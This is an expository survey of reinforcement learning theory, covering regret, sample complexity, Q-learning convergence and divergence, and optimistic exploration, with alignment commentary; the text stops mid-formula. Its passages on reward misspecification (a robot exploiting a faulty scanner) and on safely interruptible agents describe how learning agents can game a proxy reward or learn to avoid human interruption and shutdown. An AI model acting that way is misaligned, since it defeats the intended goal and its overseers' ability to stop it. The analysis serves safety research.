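# Reinforcement learning theory and agent alignment: what the theorems on regret, sample complexity and convergence say about learning agents

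## What reinforcement learning theory measures

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, called the agent, learns from rewards to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, observes the result, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total of later rewards. Murphy (2025), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Engineers have applied these methods to games, robots and self-driving cars, and now use them in the later stages of training large language models.

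Theorists ask how fast such an agent can learn, how much reward it loses while learning, and whether its updates settle on a good policy. Their results are relevant to AI alignment, the effort to build agents whose behaviour serves what their designers intend, because few other claims about learning agents have been proved. But it is easy to read too much into these results, because "optimal" has a narrow technical meaning in this field, set mostly by the definitions.

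### Decision processes, values and the Bellman equation

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a table of probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) for each state-action pair, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

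A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted total of rewards from a state onwards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy whose value is the highest possible from every state at once. This is an optimal policy, and V⋆ and Q⋆ stand for its value function and Q-function. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

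Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q⋆(s′, a′)].

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation.

In a world with two states, A and B, and discount factor γ = 0.9, an agent in A can stay, for reward 1, or go to B, for reward 0. Once in B, it receives reward 2 at every step forever. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, V⋆(B) is 2 × 10 = 20. Going to B is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying in A forever is worth 10. (Staying for one step and then going is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is Q⋆(A, stay).) The optimal policy goes immediately, and an agent that always stays has a value shortfall of 8. This result depends on the discount factor, because going is worth 2γ/(1−γ) and staying forever is worth 1/(1−γ), so going is better only when γ is above 0.5. If γ is 0.4, staying in A forever is optimal.

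If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, Q⋆ can be computed without any learning. Value iteration starts from any guess at Q⋆ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Starting from zero in the two-state world, the first sweep gives 1 for staying and 0 for going, the second 1.9 and 1.8, and the third 2.71 and 3.42. After the third sweep the better action has the higher value, although both values are still far from the true 17.2 and 18. Bringing the largest error down from 20 to 0.1 takes 51 sweeps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on how much data learning agents need, point out that the number of sweeps depends on the effective horizon, not the number of states.

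Learning comes in when the transition probabilities are unknown and the agent has only samples to go on.

### Convergence, sample complexity and regret

Convergence is the weakest kind of guarantee. It means that the agent's estimates Q_t approach Q⋆ with probability 1 as t goes to infinity. Most early results on the main algorithms were of this kind. Chen and colleagues observe that such results give little guidance on how much data an agent needs, because they hold the number of states and the horizon fixed while experience grows without limit.

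Sample complexity puts a number on the experience. Theorists usually count it in episodes, runs of H steps after which the environment resets to a starting state drawn from a distribution ρ. In the definition that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most N(ε, δ) episodes it outputs a policy π̂ with

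V⋆(ρ) − V^π̂(ρ) ≤ ε.

What the agent does during those N episodes costs it nothing under this definition. Regret, by contrast, charges for every episode. If the agent plays policy π_k in episode k, starting from state s_k, then

Regret(K) = Σ (V⋆(s_k) − V^π_k(s_k)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

The two-state world can also be run in episodes. With ten steps per episode and no discounting, going on the first step earns 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 and staying throughout earns 10, so the shortfall is again 8. An agent that stays for its first 50 episodes and goes on the first step of every later one has a total regret of 400, which never grows. Its average regret per episode therefore tends to zero, which makes it a no-regret agent. An agent that never switches has an average regret of 8 per episode. Because no-regret describes only the long-run average, a no-regret agent can still lose a lot of reward early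 on.

A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound. If regret over K episodes is at most √(CK), where C depends on the size of the problem, then the average shortfall of the policies played is at most √(CK)/K = √(C/K). A policy drawn at random from those K has an expected shortfall equal to that average, which is at most ε once K reaches C/ε². With C = 10,000, 10,000 episodes are enough for ε = 1, and a million are enough for ε = 0.1. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general result that regret of at most f·K^(1−α) leads to a sample complexity of order (f/ε)^(1/α).

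That argument bounds only the expected shortfall. After 1,000 episodes, the agent that wasted its first 50 has an average shortfall of 0.4, but a policy drawn at random from those it used has a one-in-twenty chance of having the full shortfall of 8. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Chen and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which loosens the bound on the shortfall by a factor of 1/δ. At 95% confidence the bound is 20 times looser, so reaching the same accuracy takes 400 times as many episodes. This increase is a weakness of the conversion, not a fact about learning. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) cites a lower bound of order H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, which grows only logarithmically with 1/δ. The argument also doesn't cover the last policy, which an engineer would most naturally keep, because total regret can be small even if the final episode was a bad one.

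Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound loses more than the reverse conversion. Suppose an algorithm falls short by more than ε on at most C/ε² steps. Each of those steps can add as much as 1/(1−γ) to the regret, and each of the others can add ε. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) adds the two parts and chooses the best ε, which gives regret that grows as T^(2/3) over T steps, whereas a direct regret bound often gives T^(1/2). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000. An agent tuned to a single ε need not improve beyond it. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) addresses this with a stronger requirement, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of bad episodes for every ε simultaneously. Uniform-PAC implies both a high-probability regret bound and the ordinary PAC guarantee.

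### Where the data comes from, and how hard the environment is

How many samples an agent needs depends on how it gets them. With a simulator (also called a "generative model"), it can request a sample transition from any state and action, any number of times. In online learning, it has to reach a state before it can try an action there, so its data depends on its own choices. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset that other policies produced.

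The simulator is the cleanest case. Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for an ε-optimal policy is of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. A very plain method achieves this rate: sample every state-action pair equally often, tabulate the frequencies, and compute the optimal policy as if the table were the truth. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 1,000 for the same ε, or by 10 if the tolerance grows in proportion to the range of possible values. The number of states enters only once, although the table of transition probabilities has about S²A entries. An agent can therefore find a near-optimal policy from far too little data to know how its world works.

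For episodic problems and small enough ε, the best online methods match the worst-case number of samples needed with a simulator, up to logarithmic factors, even though an online agent has to explore.

Offline learning depends on what the dataset contains. The usual measure is a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If every recorded agent in the two-state world stayed in A, the coefficient is infinite, and no amount of such data is enough to learn B's reward. Even good coverage is not sufficient. Chen and colleagues consider two actions with noisy rewards averaging 1 and 0, where the dataset holds many trials of the first and exactly one of the second. Choosing the action with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 in expectation however large the dataset grows, because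 the single trial of the worse action sometimes gives a high reward by chance. The remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting from each estimate a penalty that is larger when the estimate rests on less data.

Most of these rates describe the worst case. A minimax bound concerns the performance that the best algorithm can guarantee in the worst environment of a class, or in symbols

min over algorithms of (max over environments of E[Regret(K)]).

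An instance-dependent bound uses features of the particular environment, above all the gaps between the best action and the others, and it can be far smaller than a worst-case bound. For example, suppose a problem has one state and two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.1. For a standard algorithm with a confidence parameter of 0.05, the two formulas in Chen and colleagues give a worst-case regret bound of about 62,600 over a million rounds and an instance-dependent bound of about 3,100. Always choosing the wrong action would produce a regret of 100,000, so the worst-case bound rules out little here. However, *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that instance-dependent regret bounds do not convert directly into sample-complexity bounds. The number of episodes required depends on gaps that the agent does not know, so it may be unable to tell when it has completed enough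 episodes.

The minimax limits are now largely settled for tabular problems, which are small enough to store a separate estimate for each state and action. Chen and colleagues say this about several major MDP models, though not all, and describe the results as very recent. Online learning in discounted problems without episodes is still not fully solved. Researchers also don't yet know whether methods that store no model of the environment can match those that do when data is scarcest. Much less is certain outside the tabular case. Guarantees for function approximation, where a parameterised function generalises across states, typically rest on assumptions such as linearity, which deep neural networks do not satisfy. The monograph lists reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models among the frontiers that still lack a principled theory.

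### The reward as specified

The definition of an MDP takes the reward function as part of the problem, with no reference to the people who designed it, and Chen and colleagues assume throughout most of their treatment that the learner knows this function exactly. The simplification is harmless for the statistics, but it leaves out the hard part of alignment, which is that the reward engineers write down (the proxy reward) may differ from the one that would express what they want (the true reward).

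Suppose the two-state world is a warehouse. In state A, a robot moves one parcel per step for a reward of 1. State B is a corner where a faulty scanner registers two parcels per step, for a reward of 2, although nothing moves. As before, going to B is worth 18 and staying in A is worth 10, so a perfect learner goes to the corner and remains there with zero regret. Under the true reward, staying is worth 10 and going is worth nothing. The designers wanted the agent that stays in A, even though it falls 8 short of the optimum under the scanner's reward. More data only makes the learner go to the corner more reliably. If two reward functions differ by at most η, the value of any policy differs by at most η/(1−γ) between them. This bounds the damage in general, but here η = 2, so the bound is 20, which is the whole range of values in this example.

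So an agent can perfectly satisfy any of these guarantees and still be misaligned. The guarantees are still useful, but anyone applying one to an actual agent should ask three questions about it.

A regret guarantee is relative to a particular reward and comparison policy. Regret as defined here compares the agent with the best policy under the specified reward. A theorem could instead compare the agent with a human supervisor, or with the best policy in some restricted set, and low regret would then mean something different.

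The theorem assumes that the environment resets after each episode. Without resets, an agent in the two-state world that tries B can never return to A, which is fine if B gives a reward of 2 but ruinous if B gives none.

A convergence theorem alone gives no finite bound on how much experience an agent needs before the guarantee applies. The simulator rate does, but for a million states, ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible value, the bound is about ten trillion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

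## Q-learning: when it converges and when it diverges

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q⋆ from samples alone. The agent keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each state-action pair. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The expression in square brackets is the target, and the step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards it. The target relies on other estimates in the same table, which researchers call bootstrapping. In the two-state world, suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. Three steps in B raise its estimate to 1, then 1.95, then 2.85. If the agent then restarts in A and goes to B, the target is 0.9 × 2.85 = 2.57, and the entry for going rises from 0 to 1.28. Both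 estimates are still far too low, since the true values are 20 for B and 18 for going.

The maximum in the target refers to the best next action according to the table, even if the agent goes on to do something else. An agent can therefore act at random, or follow someone else's instructions, and still learn the values of the optimal policy. Methods that learn about one policy while following another are off-policy. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, is on-policy. Its target uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of its own behaviour, including any exploration. (The name lists the data in one update: state, action, reward, state, action.)

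### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the Q-learning table converges to Q⋆. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a more general proof. For a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 and rewards of finite variance, the estimates converge to Q⋆ with probability 1 under two conditions. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes α₁, α₂, … for each pair must satisfy

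Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞.

An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate can violate the first condition. If it starts in A with all estimates at 0 and happens to stay, the estimate for staying becomes positive while the estimate for going remains 0, so it stays forever. Its estimate for staying converges to 10, and it never learns that going is worth 18.

The condition on step sizes is easiest to understand when the agent is only estimating an average reward. Steps of αₙ = 1/n satisfy the condition, and they make the estimate the ordinary average of the rewards so far. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... shrink so quickly that at least half the weight stays on the initial guess, however much data arrives. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate never settles, and its long-run standard deviation is about 23% of that of a single reward.

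The proof combines a contraction with an argument about noise. Let F(Q) be the table that one sweep of value iteration would produce from Q. If every entry of Q is within D of its optimal value, every entry of F(Q) is within γD, because taking a maximum cannot enlarge the largest error and discounting shrinks it. A sampled target equals the corresponding entry of F(Q) plus an error that has mean zero given the history so far. Step sizes that satisfy the two conditions average these errors away.

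Tsitsiklis combines the two in stages. Suppose that from some time onwards every entry is within D of its true value. Once the accumulated noise is small enough, each update pulls its entry towards the range within γD of its true value. Because every entry is updated infinitely many times, all of them eventually stay within, say, 0.95D when γ is 0.9. Repeating the argument from each new bound shrinks the bound to zero.

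Tsitsiklis also removed a restriction that matters for real agents. He points out that the 1992 proof implicitly assumes the step sizes, including which entries change at each moment, are fixed in advance. This excludes an agent that chooses where to explore based on what it has seen. His version allows such choices as long as the agent makes them before it sees the next sample.

However, the theorem puts no limit on how long the stages last. In a world with one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 100 when γ = 0.99, and each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01α. Halving the initial error takes about 10³⁰ updates with αₙ = 1/n but only 100 with αₙ = 1/(1 + 0.01n), although both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions.

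### How much data Q-learning needs

In 1994 Tsitsiklis named the rate of convergence as a direction for further research. He also remarked that Q-learning makes inefficient use of information, since it uses each piece only once. Later work has measured how inefficient it is. With a simulator and well-chosen step sizes, plain Q-learning needs a number of samples of order

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

to bring every entry within ε of Q⋆, against the minimax rate of SA / ((1−γ)³ε²). For 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is roughly 10¹¹ samples against 10⁹, leaving out constants and logarithms.

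The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects a real limit of Q-learning, not just loose analysis. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) gives an MDP with only four states and two actions on which Q-learning has a mean squared error of at least order 1/((1−γ)⁴T) after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for both constant step sizes and steps like 1/(1 + 0.01n). Chen and colleagues restate this result and extend the paper's upper bound to the full range of accuracies.

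Overestimation is the usual explanation for why Q-learning falls short of the minimax rate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 too high. Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, which passes the error back to earlier states. With only one action per state, there is no maximum to take, and the same kind of update, called temporal-difference (TD) learning, reaches the minimax rate. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the bound on Q-learning's overestimation is larger than the bound on its underestimation by a factor of 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.99.

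Without a simulator, the agent updates only the state-action pairs it visits. For a single unbroken run under a fixed policy, 1/μ replaces SA in the formula, where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited pair. If that pair comes up once in a million steps, the number of steps required for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 rises to about 10¹⁴. The run also needs extra steps at the start, depending on how quickly the influence of its starting point fades.

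### Divergence with function approximation

The convergence guarantee assumes that Q-learning stores its values in a table, where changing one entry does not change the others. With function approximation, states share parameters, and the estimates can keep moving away from the correct values indefinitely.

Take two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is the only parameter. Each state has one action, all rewards are 0, and the first state leads to the second. The true values are both 0, which w = 0 represents perfectly. Now suppose the agent updates only on the transition from the first state to the second. The target is γ · 2w, the current estimate is w, and the update is

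w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w · (1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08. Starting from w = 1, the target is 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the second state's estimate from 2 to 2.16, which makes the next target 1.944. The gap between w and its target therefore grows with each update. After 100 updates w has grown about 2,200-fold, and it grows without limit whenever γ is above 0.5.

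The failure depends on combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them stops the growth in this example. Without bootstrapping, the target is the reward that actually follows, which is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9. With a table, the first state's estimate would approach 0.9 times the second's, which is wrong but finite.

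The third ingredient concerns how often the agent updates each state. Suppose the second state leads to the end of the episode. Updating it multiplies w by 1 − 4α = 0.6, so an agent that learns from whole episodes multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648 per episode, and w soon approaches zero. w still shrinks if the agent updates the second state once for every six updates of the first, but it grows if the agent does so only once for every seven.

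Murphy notes that TD learning with linear function approximation converges to a good approximation when the data is on-policy. He attributes divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective. Ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps reduces a fixed error measure, whereas a bootstrapping step changes the target as well as the estimate. Divergence can occur even without neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a small Markov process, constructed by Baird in 1995, on which TD learning with a linear approximation diverges.

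Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, combine all three ingredients. They learn from a store of past experience, much of which comes from older policies. Engineers usually compute the targets with a frozen copy of the network that they refresh from time to time. In the two-state example, refreshing the copy every 100 updates would cut the growth of w over those updates from 2,200-fold to 1.8-fold, but w would still go to infinity.

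Q-learning has been more stable in practice than the counterexamples suggest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tests when the combination causes problems in deep Q-networks. According to *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020), deep methods seem to show "soft" divergence, in which estimates become unrealistically large but remain finite. This describes the usual form of the problem but not what share of training runs it affects. The same paper cites evidence that using several real rewards before bootstrapping helps off-policy deep learning, even without the correction that theory calls for.

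Newer work still treats divergence as a risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that deep Q-networks share it. *Learning to Play* (2026) says that the triad is a reason to prefer on-policy learning, but cites an example in which on-policy training diverges too. No general theorem guarantees that a deep Q-network will train stably, so its builders have to check its value estimates during training. If rewards have a known maximum, they can check whether any estimate exceeds that maximum divided by 1−γ, since no true value can.

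### Interrupting a learning agent

The tabular theorem has one well-known application to alignment. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot if it is outside and carries it in. If these interruptions count as part of the task, going outside looks less rewarding, and the robot may learn to stay in. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) use this example to ask how people can interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

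Orseau and Armstrong first treat an interruption as a change in the agent's policy rather than in its environment. When an operator presses the button, the agent switches temporarily, with probability θ, from its own policy π to an interruption policy such as standing still. Otherwise it continues with π. They call π safely interruptible if, for any interruption policy and any rule for when to interrupt, θ can rise to 1 over time while π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. The agent should end up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again.

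Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. In the paper's example, γ is 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a gives 1, unless an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2, while choosing b once and then always a is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. If interruptions happen at least half the time in state 2, always choosing a earns less than 1.75. Always choosing b earns 1.8, because the agent never enters the state where interruptions occur.

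Q-learning still learns to choose a. Its target for entering state 2 uses the highest entry there, so a forced b changes only the entry for b. More generally, the convergence theorem holds however the actions are chosen, as long as every state-action pair keeps getting updates, so interruptions don't affect the limit. SARSA's target uses the action actually taken next, even if it was forced. SARSA therefore learns the value of being interrupted, settles on b, and stays 0.2 per step below the optimum. A small change fixes this: when an interruption occurs, the modified version draws the next action in the target from π instead of using the forced action. Its estimates then converge to the same values as they would without interruptions.

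Both positive results require enough exploration. If the operator always interrupts in some state and the agent always complies, the agent never learns about the other actions there, so θ has to stay below 1 at every finite time. Orseau and Armstrong show that after n visits to a state, the agent can explore with probability c/√n and comply with probability θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1, and still meet this requirement. In a state where the operator always wants to interrupt, an action that the agent takes only by exploring then has a chance of cc′/(mn) on the n-th visit, where m is the number of actions. These chances add up to infinity, but slowly. With two actions and both constants equal to 1, the expected number of tries in the first million visits is about seven. After 10,000 visits, the agent still ignores an interruption 1% of the time. Orseau and Armstrong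 leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

The result also requires the other conditions of the tabular theorem. The MDP must be finite, and every state must be reachable from every other, so there can be no traps. The proof does not cover deep Q-networks. Interruptions might even make their training less stable, because an override that keeps the agent out of a state also prevents updates there, and missing updates made w grow in the two-state example.

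A further assumption is that the operator has specified the reward correctly. If an operator keeps stopping the robot with the faulty scanner on its way to the corner, a safely interruptible robot still converges to a policy of going there, because the definition requires that interruptions not affect what it learns. The interruptions can therefore prevent damage at the time without correcting the robot's goal.

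The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, but the result covers a narrow part of that problem. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the probability that the agent complies once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it. Whether a person can reach the button, and what else they do after pressing it, are part of the environment. If a press leads to an hour in the repair shop with no reward, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid that loss of reward, like any other, if it can.

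The guarantee can fail for an agent that predicts when its overseers will interrupt and chooses the policy that earns the most reward given those interruptions. In the example, that policy is to choose b and keep away from state 2. Orseau and Armstrong prove that such a policy is not safely interruptible in general. Greater intelligence alone does not cause this failure. They also prove a weaker guarantee, about the long-run average shortfall, for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic computable environment and evaluates its plans as though it will carry them out without interference. They say it is unclear whether every kind of algorithm can be made safe in this way, for example policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

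Leaving interruptions out of the agent's plans is also a problem when the agent should prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off every night at 2 a.m., a case they think may need an entirely different solution. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, which it can do only if it expects the shutdown.

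## Regret bounds for agents that explore optimistically

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action but does not specify which to try next. Most algorithms with proven regret bounds choose actions optimistically. The agent assigns each action the highest value still plausible given the data, then takes the action with the highest assigned value.

Suppose an agent in the two-state world has episodes of ten steps and knows that no step gives a reward above 2 and that one try reveals what an action does. If it stays in A throughout the first episode, it still hasn't tried going to B, so it values going at 20, the highest possible total for ten steps. Staying for one step and then going is worth at most 1 + 18 = 19, so the agent goes at the start of the second episode. It discovers that going gives no reward and that B gives 2 per step, and its estimate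 for going falls to the correct value, 18. It goes to B at the start of every later episode, because no alternative is worth more than 17. If B had given no reward, the agent would have received 10 less in the second episode than by staying in A, and it would have stayed in A from then on. Acting on an optimistic estimate loses no reward if the estimate is accurate, and produces the data that corrects the estimate if it is too high.

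### UCBVI step by step

When outcomes are random, one try is not enough, and the agent needs a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. The standard algorithm is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transition probabilities. Before each episode it does the following:

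1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and how often each next state followed, N(s, a, s′).
2. It estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).
3. It gives each pair it has tried a bonus, b(s, a) = 7HL / √N(s, a). Here L = ln(5SAT/δ), where T is the total number of steps and δ is the accepted probability of failure.
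4. It plans backwards from the last step of the episode, using Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) + b(s, a), where V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) in that state. It caps every estimate at H, gives untried pairs the value H, and never raises an estimate from one episode to the next.

It then takes the action with the highest Q_h at every step of the episode.

Halving the bonus takes four times as many tries. For H = 10, S = 100, A = 5, δ = 0.05 and 10¹⁰ steps, L is about 34 and the bonus is about 2,370/√n after n tries. Until the agent has tried an action about 56,000 times in a given state, the bonus alone exceeds 10, the highest total reward possible in an episode. Reducing the bonus to 1 takes 5.6 million tries. It is this large partly because the estimates must stay above the true values for every state-action pair, step and episode at once, with 95% probability.

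### Why the bonuses bound the regret

Let V_k(s_k) be the agent's estimate of what it will earn in episode k, starting from state s_k under its policy π_k. If the estimates are optimistic, V_k(s_k) is at least V⋆(s_k), so

V⋆(s_k) − V^π_k(s_k) ≤ V_k(s_k) − V^π_k(s_k).

The left side is the regret of the episode, which the agent cannot compute because it doesn't know V⋆. The right side is the agent's estimate of its policy's value minus the policy's true value. These two values differ only because of the bonuses and the errors in the estimated transition probabilities during the episode. Since each bonus is about as large as the error it covers, total regret is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses on the pairs the agent visits, plus smaller terms.

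That sum grows slowly. For a pair that the agent visits N times, 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is at most 2√N, so 100 visits contribute about 18.6 instead of the 100 they would contribute if the terms did not shrink. The total is largest when the T steps are spread evenly over the SA pairs, so it is at most SA × 2√(T/SA) = 2√(SAT). Multiplying by the H in the bonus gives a regret bound of order H√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors.

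Azar and colleagues then remove a factor of √H. The simple bonus is large enough to allow the next state's value to vary by as much as H at every step. But an episode's total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H², and the variances of the next-state values along the episode add up to no more than that. The average variance per step is therefore at most H, rather than H². A bonus based on the estimated variance is typically closer to √(H/n) than to H/√n, which reduces the regret to order √(HSAT).

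### The minimax rate and the waiting period

Every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order √(HSAT). To see why, suppose one choice in each episode determines whether the agent's reward for the rest of the episode is about H or zero, with odds close to even. After K episodes spread over SA state-action pairs, the agent has tried each pair K/(SA) times, which is too few to detect a difference in average reward smaller than about H√(SA/K). It can therefore lose about that much reward per episode, or H√(SAK) over K episodes, which equals √(HSAT) because T = HK.

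UCBVI's regret bound reaches this rate only after H³S³A steps, because it also has a term of order H²S²A that does not depend on the length of the run. For H = 10, S = 100 and A = 5, that term is 5 million, and the leading term overtakes it only after 5 billion steps. At 10¹⁰ steps the leading term is about 7 million, or 0.0007 per step.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With the constants in Azar and colleagues' theorem and δ = 0.05, the bound at 10¹⁰ steps is about 1,600 times the largest total reward the agent could earn. The bound drops below that maximum only after about 25 trillion steps. UCBVI may perform much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

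*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* calls the waiting period an "enormous burn-in cost" and removes it with an algorithm that matches the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes. Its rate has an extra factor of √H because the transition probabilities in its setting can change from one step of the episode to the next. The agent then can't use what it learns about a state at step 3 to predict transitions from the same state at step 4, so there are in effect HS states instead of S. Replacing S by HS turns √(HSAT) into √(H²SAT), which some papers write as √(H³SAK). In the running example, this raises the rate at 10¹⁰ steps from 7 million to 22 million. However, the rate falls below the largest possible regret after only HSA = 5,000 episodes, or 50,000 steps, ignoring logarithms.

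An optimistic variant of Q-learning can also reach the minimax rate, although plain Q-learning falls short of it with a simulator. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives such a variant, which stores no transition model and has regret of order √(H²SAT) + H⁶SA, up to logarithms. The waiting period before the first term dominates grows in proportion to S rather than S³, but also in proportion to H¹⁰.

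The logarithmic factors can be large. *Closing the Log Gap*, from October 2026, compares the earlier bounds and finds an extra factor of log K in the bound for UCBVI and (log K)^2.5 in the bound for the method without a waiting period. For a billion episodes, these factors are about 21 and 2,000. The paper gives the first algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(H³SAK), with no logarithmic factor, for large enough K.

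The earlier algorithms have an extra logarithm in their regret bounds because they put a fixed log K into every bonus to keep every estimate above the true value. In the new algorithm, the logarithm shrinks as the agent gathers data on a state-action pair. Some estimates then fall too low, and the agent may neglect the best action for a while, but the paper proves that the total regret this adds is of the same order as the minimax rate. The agent with the best known rate is therefore not strictly optimistic. It still has a waiting period, of at least 5 billion episodes in the running example, and the case where transitions are the same at every step remains open.

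### Without resets: UCRL2 and the diameter

All the bounds above assume that the environment resets after every H steps. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, drops this assumption. The agent keeps the set of transition tables compatible with its data, finds the one in which it could earn the most reward, and follows the best policy for that table until it has enough new data to plan again. The comparison policy is the one with the highest long-run average reward.

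The diameter D takes the place of the horizon. For each ordered pair of states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. D is the longest of these average times. An agent that makes a bad move can get back to where it was in about D steps, which limits how much reward it loses. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) gives UCRL2's regret as order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound is √(DSAT), according to *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025). With D = 10, S = 100 states and A = 5 actions, the first formula gives about 220 million and the second about 7 million at T = 10¹⁰ steps.

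A single hard-to-reach state can make the guarantee useless. If a warehouse has a storeroom that takes 10,000 steps to reach, UCRL2's bound at 10¹⁰ steps exceeds the largest possible regret, even if nothing in the storeroom matters. In the two-state world, the agent can never get from B back to A, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Other definitions of regret stay finite in such environments but can leave out the loss from getting trapped. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, adapt UCBVI to learning without resets and measure regret from the states the agent actually reaches. They point out that an agent can get stuck in bad states early on, so low regret does not ensure that it has learned a good policy.

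### When the best action is clearly better

The minimax rate describes environments in which the best actions are hard to tell from the others. The gap of an action is V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a), the amount lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. On the first step of the ten-step episode, staying in A has a gap of 18 − 17 = 1. If all the gaps are large, the agent can rule out bad actions sooner, and its regret grows with log T instead of √T.

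The reason is easiest to see with a single state. Suppose the bonus after n tries is c√(log T / n), where c is a constant. The agent stops choosing an action with gap Δ once its bonus is below Δ, which takes about c² log T / Δ² tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret from that action is about c² log T / Δ. Halving the gap halves the regret per try but quadruples the number of tries, so the total doubles.

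With many states, a bad action can stay attractive because the agent is still uncertain about the states it leads to. Earlier analyses dealt with this by assuming that the agent visits every state often enough, and some of their bounds apply only after an exponentially large number of episodes. Simchowitz and Jamieson avoid this assumption. For a whole family of optimistic algorithms, they show regret of order

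Σ H³/gap(s, a) · log T,

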